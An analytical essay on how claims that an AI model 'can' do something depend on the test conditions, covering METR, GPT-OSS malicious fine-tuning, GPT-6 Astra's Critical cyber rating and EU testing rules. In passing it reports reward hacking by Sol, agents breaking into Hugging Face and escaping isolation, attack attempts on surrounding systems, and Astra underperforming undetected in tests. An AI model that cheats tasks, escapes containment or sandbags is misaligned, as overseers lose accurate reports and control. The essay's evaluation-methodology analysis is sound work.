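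METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says they had an informal understanding that the review was about confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review.

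The higher estimates don't contradict the estimate of 11.3 hours, because they use different rules for what counts as success. Schwarz argued that context restricts what counts as doing an act, for ability in general. A customer who wants working software can't use a model that copies the expected answer, because the customer won't have an answer for it to copy. Someone who wants to know whether a model can break out of a restricted environment may count the same attempt as a success at breaking out, which is a different task from writing the software.

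The three rules also leave open a factual question about how often Sol would have succeeded if it hadn't cheated. Fixing the bugs and repeating the tasks would help answer it. Changing the instructions might help too, since METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### Disagreements about facts

Other disagreements remain because someone is, or may be, wrong about the facts. Some are about a result, such as whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's Olympiad proofs would have earned full marks. Qualified markers could answer that by reading the proofs. Others are about a prediction, such as whether a 2026 model would help novices in the laboratory more than the 2025 models did. Only a new trial would answer that directly.

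Researchers agree on the conditions under which models fail at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but they still disagree about whether slips or weak reasoning explain the failures. Stating the conditions more fully can't settle this question about mechanism. However, the two explanations lead to different expectations about untested set-ups, such as one that chooses each move by vote.

### Which conditions people ought to mean

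Some disputes continue even when the parties agree about all the results and about what each party meant. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have tasted the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each is right by their own standard of spiciness. But they are also deciding whether to add more spice, and cooks tend to stop adding it once everyone calls the food spicy, so each is pressing the other to adopt a standard.

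Plunkett and Sundell call this *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people use a word in competing ways to influence how others use it. They distinguish it from a factual dispute about usage. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in this country and two locals give different answers, one of them may be mistaken about the local standard. Oscar and Callie's dispute is different because they have no settled standard to be mistaken about.

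In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett say that people negotiate, among other things, the parameters that context normally sets. The paper does not apply the idea to AI, but the facts a speaker holds fixed when saying "can" are one such parameter. The idea also suggests an answer to a puzzle about contextualism. If a phonetician says that Lewis can speak Finnish and a recruiter replies "No, he can't", both may be right, yet the reply feels like a contradiction, perhaps because the recruiter is rejecting the phonetician's choice of conditions.

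The argument over GPT-6 Astra fits this description. OpenAI and ARC Prize both accept the model's scores with the two harnesses. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed term with two new ones, which he calls the *subscript gambit*. We might use "can₁" for what Astra can do with its earlier reasoning available and "can₂" for what it can do with notes alone. Astra can₁ match the human baseline but cannot₂ match it. People may accept both statements and still disagree about which ability is better evidence of general intelligence and which score belongs in a headline.

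Calling such a dispute a negotiation over words may make it sound less important than it is. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiation of this kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Something similar seems true of disputes about "can". If two people adopt the subscripts and still argue about whether to release a model, they weren't arguing mainly about the word. The word may have been all that divided them if they stop, but its meaning can still matter, as Chalmers notes of terms in laws and contracts. For example, whether a supplier owes a refund for software it promised "can process invoices" may depend on what the phrase covers.

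### Whether people and machines should have the same aids

People and models start with different abilities, so it is hard to make a comparison between them fair by giving both the same aids, as people often propose. A person remembers her last move without help, for example, but a model may need a harness for that. A contestant at the Mathematical Olympiad works on paper, while a model can use its private reasoning for some of the same purposes. Giving both four and a half hours doesn't make the conditions equal either, because a company can run many copies of the model in that time.

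Preparation differs as well. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, point out that a worse model may beat a better one because its training data were closer to the test. A weaker student may likewise beat a stronger one by practising on past exam papers, but a model may have read far more of these papers than any student could.

A workable rule is to exclude an aid if it does the part of the task the test is meant to measure. A calculator spoils a test of arithmetic but not necessarily a test of physics, whether a person or a model uses it. By this rule, Apple was entitled to forbid programs when testing the ability to follow a procedure, and Lawrence Chan was entitled to want them allowed if the question is who would get the job done. The rule doesn't determine which of these abilities is worth testing, so people who disagree about that will also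 disagree about which aids to allow.

### Whether a capability is a stable property

The strongest opposing view is that people who focus on the word "can" mistake bad measurement for variation in meaning. On this view, a capability is a stable property of a system, which tests measure well or badly. A cup of tea has one temperature even if three thermometers give different readings, and the remedy is to get better thermometers, not to define "hot" relative to each thermometer. Similarly, if a model scores 13 points on one test of mathematical ability and 35 on another, at least one of the tests may have measured that ability poorly.

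Voudouris and colleagues give the most careful version of this view. They define capabilities as *dispositions*, properties that consist in how something would behave under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if struck hard enough. Dispositions depend on causes in the object and its surroundings, and they come in degrees, so one glass may be more fragile than another.

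They think ordinary benchmarks don't measure dispositions at all. Suppose we had no theory of heat and tested a cup of tea with eight indicators, including some tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight reacted, we might report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. That number would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it would also depend on which indicators we happened to have. A score of 62.5% on a collection of maths problems has the same fault, because we can't tell from it which features of a problem make the model fail.

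Their alternative is to keep the system the same, vary the conditions thought to matter, and record how the chance of success changes. They write this chance as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the context and the properties θ of the system. For arithmetic, v is a correct answer, and π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum requires. Testers have to measure these features independently of the model's performance, or "difficult" would just mean whatever the model gets wrong.

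A contextualist can accept nearly all of this. The mapping from conditions to success rates stays the same whoever is talking. But the mapping doesn't say which conditions a speaker has in mind, or what rate is good enough. Suppose that two models multiply numbers with these success rates:

| Digits in each number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 92% |
| 4 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 30% | 70% |

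"Model A can multiply eight-digit numbers" is true at a threshold of 25% and false at 50%, even though the model is the same. There is also no single answer to which model is better at multiplication, because A is better with short numbers and B with long ones. The whole table is the best description, and a claim that uses "can" covers only part of it.

The two views also partly agree about where the system ends. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model with safety filters to a glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are harder to break. They say there is "no universally correct choice of subject", so testers must specify whether they are measuring the model alone or the whole product. They also say that a model with tools has different capabilities from the same model without them, but elsewhere they list tool availability as a feature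 of the context that a tester might vary. The same harness can therefore belong to the system in one study and to its circumstances in another, which is close to what Harding and Sharadin found.

The dispositional view still offers two corrections to contextualism. The first is that some tests, such as Apple's unsolvable river crossings, are bad tests. The second is a distinction between capabilities, which show in how behaviour changes with the demands of a task, and *propensities*, which show in how it changes with incentives. Sol's cheating may partly reflect a propensity. Testers could check for this by varying how strictly the prompt forbids shortcuts while keeping the task equally hard. METR's three estimates instead combine what Sol could solve with how often it cheated.

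So far the proposal is more a research programme than a usable method. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate it with toy examples and acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features make a problem hard for a language model. They hope testers will eventually be able to use a model's performance on harmless tasks to infer how it would do on dangerous ones with a similar structure, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. That would help developers who have to support a claim that their model cannot do something. But such inferences can be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, and its failures with eight would have been hard to predict from that result.

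### Who gains from leaving the conditions out

A more suspicious explanation of vague claims is that they suit the people who make them. In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models on their websites, focusing on models from 2024 and 2025. They found long lists of things that have little in common. OpenAI's page for GPT-5 lists both "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk", and on its page for Gemini 3, Google promises that customers can "learn anything", "build anything" and "plan anything".

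Zhang and colleagues compare this to the way employers talk about skills. "Communication" and "planning" sound like single skills that a worker takes from job to job, although planning a date and planning a marketing campaign have different standards of success. They call the vagueness of such terms strategic and argue that it helps companies present a model as useful for everything. Under the schema, "plan anything" has no success rule or reliability threshold, so it is hard to say what would disprove it.

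The study interprets a selection of marketing pages and describes its own view as partial and centred on the West, especially America. It did not set out to test whether the claims were true, and it did not count how often companies state their conditions or show what any company intended. People with nothing to sell also leave conditions out when they say "can", and the companies behind the marketing pages also publish technical reports that state many of their conditions.

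Still, a company that advertises an ability is safest if it doesn't say which set-up it means, because one suitable set-up is enough to make "can" true. If a customer complains, the company can point to one that works. When the subject is danger, the company has the opposite interest, because "it can't" is easiest to defend if it covers only the product with its safeguards on. Critics are similarly tempted to leave out the details of a narrow test, because a failure makes a better headline without them.

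A claim can also mislead while being literally true. Plunkett and Sundell mention Sally, a bright pupil who was able to solve the last problem in an exam but gave up before she reached it. Saying that she "was able to solve it" may suggest that she did. Advertising a model as able to draft contracts similarly suggests that it will do so in the product on sale. A buyer whose version fails can fairly complain, even if the model succeeds in the company's own harness.

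## Choosing the conditions that fit the decision

Knowing that "can" depends on the held-fixed facts doesn't tell anyone which facts to hold fixed. That depends on what they need the answer for. A firm that wants contracts drafted and an official who worries about cyberattacks may ask about the same model, but they should test it differently, because they are concerned with different users. One principle covers both cases:

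The permitted set-ups should be those that will be available to whoever could bring about the outcome at stake, for as long as the decision stands.

The outcome may be one the decision-maker wants, such as a well-drafted contract, or one she fears. No published work seems to state the principle in this general form, though European and company rules on testing apply parts of it.

### Five decisions

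A firm buying a product needs to know what its own staff can do with it, so the test should use their prompts and the product as sold, with its safeguards on. A score that the supplier's engineers got with a better harness is irrelevant unless the harness comes with the product. The supplier may also change the model's weights during the contract, so the firm may need to repeat the test.

When a company releases a model through an interface such as a website, it keeps the weights on its own servers. Any user might cause harm, so the permitted set-ups include every trick users might try against the safeguards. They don't include fine-tuning unless the company offers it. A thief who copied the weights would escape these limits, so the company also has to consider how likely theft is. But it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, so its decision stands only until the next review.

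A developer that releases the weights gives up that control. Anyone with suitable computers can remove the safeguards and train the model further, using methods that may not exist yet.

An official who writes a legal duty doesn't know which models it will apply to. A list of prompts and tools would soon go out of date, so the official should instead specify how developers must work out the conditions from the likely users and attackers. A forecaster has to allow for future methods too. For example, a forecast of whether AI can complete a firm's tax returns by 2028 shouldn't assume that it will use today's harnesses.

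| Decision | Who could bring about the outcome | Permitted set-ups | How long the decision stands | Reliability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | The buyer's staff | The product as sold, with the staff's own prompts | The length of the contract | High if mistakes are costly |
| Releasing a model behind an interface | Any user, and anyone who might steal the weights | Everything the interface allows, including attacks on the safeguards | Until the next review | Low if attackers can retry unnoticed |
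| Releasing weights | Anyone who can run or train the model | Any harness, no safeguards, and as much training as attackers could afford | Permanently | Very low if attackers can check their results |
| Setting a legal duty | The users and attackers in each risk scenario | Whatever those people could use | Until lawmakers change it | Fixed in advance for each kind of harm |
| Forecasting | People at the forecast date | The models and methods expected by then | Until the forecast date | Whatever the question specifies |

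### When a rare success matters

The thresholds differ so much because failures harm some people far more than others. Suppose a success is worth V to the user, she loses L from a failure, and each attempt costs c to run. If the model succeeds with probability p, her average gain per attempt is pV − (1 − p)L − c, which is positive only if p is greater than (c + L) / (V + L).

Suppose a firm uses a model to answer customers' letters. Each correct reply saves $5, and each wrong one costs $95 in refunds and lost business. Even if the model costs nothing to run, it has to be right more than 95% of the time to be worth using.

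Suppose an attacker uses a model to search a copy of a program on his own computer for a flaw worth $100,000 to him. Each attempt costs $2, and a failure costs nothing more, because he can run the program to see whether an attack works. He gains on average if the model succeeds more than once in 50,000 attempts. If he has to make his attempts on a live network, where a failure might alert the defenders and cost him $50,000, the model has to succeed about a third of the time.

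These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that people value everything in money. It also shows that the success rate people need depends partly on how easily they can discard failures, whether they are customers or attackers. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard them as easily as the attacker can, so a success rate of 1% may suit her. A novice following instructions for a weapon may be unable to tell whether they are right, so he needs a more reliable model.

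### What OpenAI tested before it released GPT-OSS

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-OSS-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the larger one before the release.

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by measuring how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, but a determined attacker would train the model not to refuse. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training the model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

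They therefore played the part of an attacker. They assumed one with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They called their method *malicious fine-tuning*. It had two parts:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities.
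2. They trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, with a browser and a command line.

Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate the most harm such an attacker could do with the model. They published only general details and did not release the trained versions.

They used two baselines. The first was o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High" capability in both fields. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was the open-weight models that attackers could already download, since a release adds less danger if something equally useful is available.

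In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two were about equal on average. The fine-tuned model was generally better than other open-weight models, often by a small margin, but worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, its score on the hardest hacking puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, none of the models completed any of five exercises on simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

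By extending a curve fitted to their results, Wallace and colleagues also estimated that solving 75% of the hardest puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

They concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI says this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

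### How far the GPT-OSS result reaches

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better than they did. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their harnesses were simple. An attacker might also restore the biological data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. This may not help much, because GPT-OSS did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data did not have the same filtering.

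The researchers fine-tuned their own model, GPT-OSS, but not the other open-weight models in the comparison, which might also have improved. The comparison may therefore overstate how much danger the release added.

But a small addition isn't always harmless. If ten releases in a row each improve slightly on the best model available, every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, even though attackers end up with a much better model. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk too.

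A harder problem is that the weights will be available permanently, but OpenAI tested them with the methods of mid-2025. People kept finding new ways to run the model after the testing ended. In 2026, for example, GPT-OSS-20b detected the FreeBSD flaw when run in AISLE's scanner. Detecting one known flaw is far short of High capability, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong.

"Worst-case" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. Under OpenAI's own framework, any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. The study is good evidence about one kind of attacker at one time.

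### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

The same principle applies to GPT-6 Astra, a model whose weights OpenAI keeps. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. It said that "with the right tools and access", the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

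The public product is much more restricted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers would get Astra within days, but only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities. OpenAI notes that its published cyber results reflect a special access programme for defenders, not the default configuration. So "Astra can develop attacks on well-protected systems" may be true of the model with that access, even though most ChatGPT customers would be right to say "Astra can't help me with that."

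A customer who wants help with security should care about what the public product can do. The rating has to cover more people, including testers with special access, thieves who might copy the weights and users who get past the safeguards. A high refusal rate isn't enough by itself to stop that last group, because people can keep trying. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse.

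The model could also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse it. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The filters on the public product do not restrict a model running inside OpenAI, so the permitted set-ups must include those in which the company trains and tests it. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the break-in. When OpenAI later gave models a similar opportunity to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These tests measured the models' tendency to attack rather than their ability to do so.

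### What the rules say about elicitation

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may meet these duties by following a code of practice or in other ways, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on severe risks. Companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and in particular must do two things:

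1. match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario
2. match the way people are expected to use the model, for example with similar tools and surrounding software.

A test that met only the first requirement could miss accidents in ordinary products, and one that met only the second could miss what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model. Under the code, testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. If a company's judgement that the risk is acceptable depends on its safeguards, it must test them against deliberate attacks. Companies must generally use independent testers as well, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

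OpenAI's framework applies to one company but is more specific about the set-up. Under the framework, tests should approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get from the system. They should use the highest capability settings, the best harnesses available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, can require a new assessment.

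Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, also depend partly on who the user is.

| | Actor | Resources | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Misuse actors in each scenario, and expected users | At least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to those actors | The model's whole life, with repeated assessment |
| OpenAI's framework | The attacker in its threat model | Best current harnesses, almost no refusals, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Current methods, with reassessment as they change |
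| Anthropic's 2026 biology tests | People with basic training, and well-resourced teams | A version with its safeguards against harmful requests removed | Judged again for the next version, Mythos 5.1 |

As long as a company can still restrict its model, repeated assessment can partly keep up with attackers. Redwood Research points out that a red team can read the same published research on fine-tuning and harnesses as the attackers it stands in for.

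These rules still leave a lot to the companies, which set their own levels of acceptable risk under the code. A commentary on OpenAI's policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the policy doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's requirements with the practice of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of its entries cites flexible token limits in cyber tests and results based on five attempts in some weapons knowledge tests. Details like these help readers judge whether the elicitation matched what a real attacker would do.

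Models may also underperform on purpose, and the code requires methods that minimise this risk. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to overcome the underperformance or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was able to underperform in tests without being noticed when testers used adversarial instructions to push it to do so. OpenAI adds that Astra was generally less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

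Company rules can change quickly. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published a second document explaining how its practices fit California law and the European code. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It released Astra about two weeks after Constantin's report, apparently without publishing the new version first.

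### Reporting the conditions

Readers can't tell whether a test suits their decision unless the developer reports how it was done. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard began as a checklist of common shortcomings in developers' reports and was revised after comments from specialists. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

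*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from the spring of 2025. The reports came out before the standard, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer ignored it. The scores measure how well developers described their tests, not how good the tests were. Even a clearly described test would be little use to someone deciding whether to release weights if it used default prompting.

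For the invented payroll model M, a full report of one result might read:

"In March 2026, two security engineers tested the 3 March version of M on 200 unfamiliar payroll programs. They ran it at its default temperature, with the supplier's harness, a code search tool, the standard safeguards and no further training. Using a prompt they had developed on other programs, they got M to name the faulty line in 110 of the 200, with one attempt at each."

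This gives the model, the set-up, the users, the success rule and the success rate, and lets readers decide whether 55% is enough. It's too long for a headline, but "With expert prompts and tools, M found about half the faults" keeps the conditions that made the most difference. "M can find faults" leaves out the expert prompting, and M scored 12% with default prompting.

A report of failure should also say how many prompts and tools the testers tried, and for how long.

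### Testing too narrowly or too widely

Tests that are too narrow can make dangerous models look safe. If OpenAI had tested only how GPT-OSS behaved by default, it would have learned how often the model refused, but not what an attacker could do with it after removing the refusals. Buyers can also reject a useful product because it was tested without the tools it normally comes with.

Tests that are too wide have the opposite effect. A buyer may pay for abilities that appear only when an expert uses the model, or a developer may restrict a model because of attacks that nobody could afford to carry out. Restrictions have drawbacks even when they are justified. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for the company's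 new monitoring at about 20%.

Wide tests can also be dangerous, because testers have to remove some protections. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their cyber abilities. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed containing models in isolated environments as its protection during research, but in July the agents had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them.

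Developers can save work by first testing the least restricted version of the model that a relevant attacker could obtain. If a capable red team can't get dangerous help from that version, it is unlikely to do better with the safeguards on, because a finding that the model can't help under wider conditions also covers narrower ones. If the red team succeeds, developers can then test whether the safeguards would stop the people who will have access.

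How much testing is worthwhile also depends on whether the developer can reverse the decision. OpenAI could give a few testers access to Astra's cyber abilities first and widen access later, correcting some mistakes along the way. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, so it has more reason to test widely before release.
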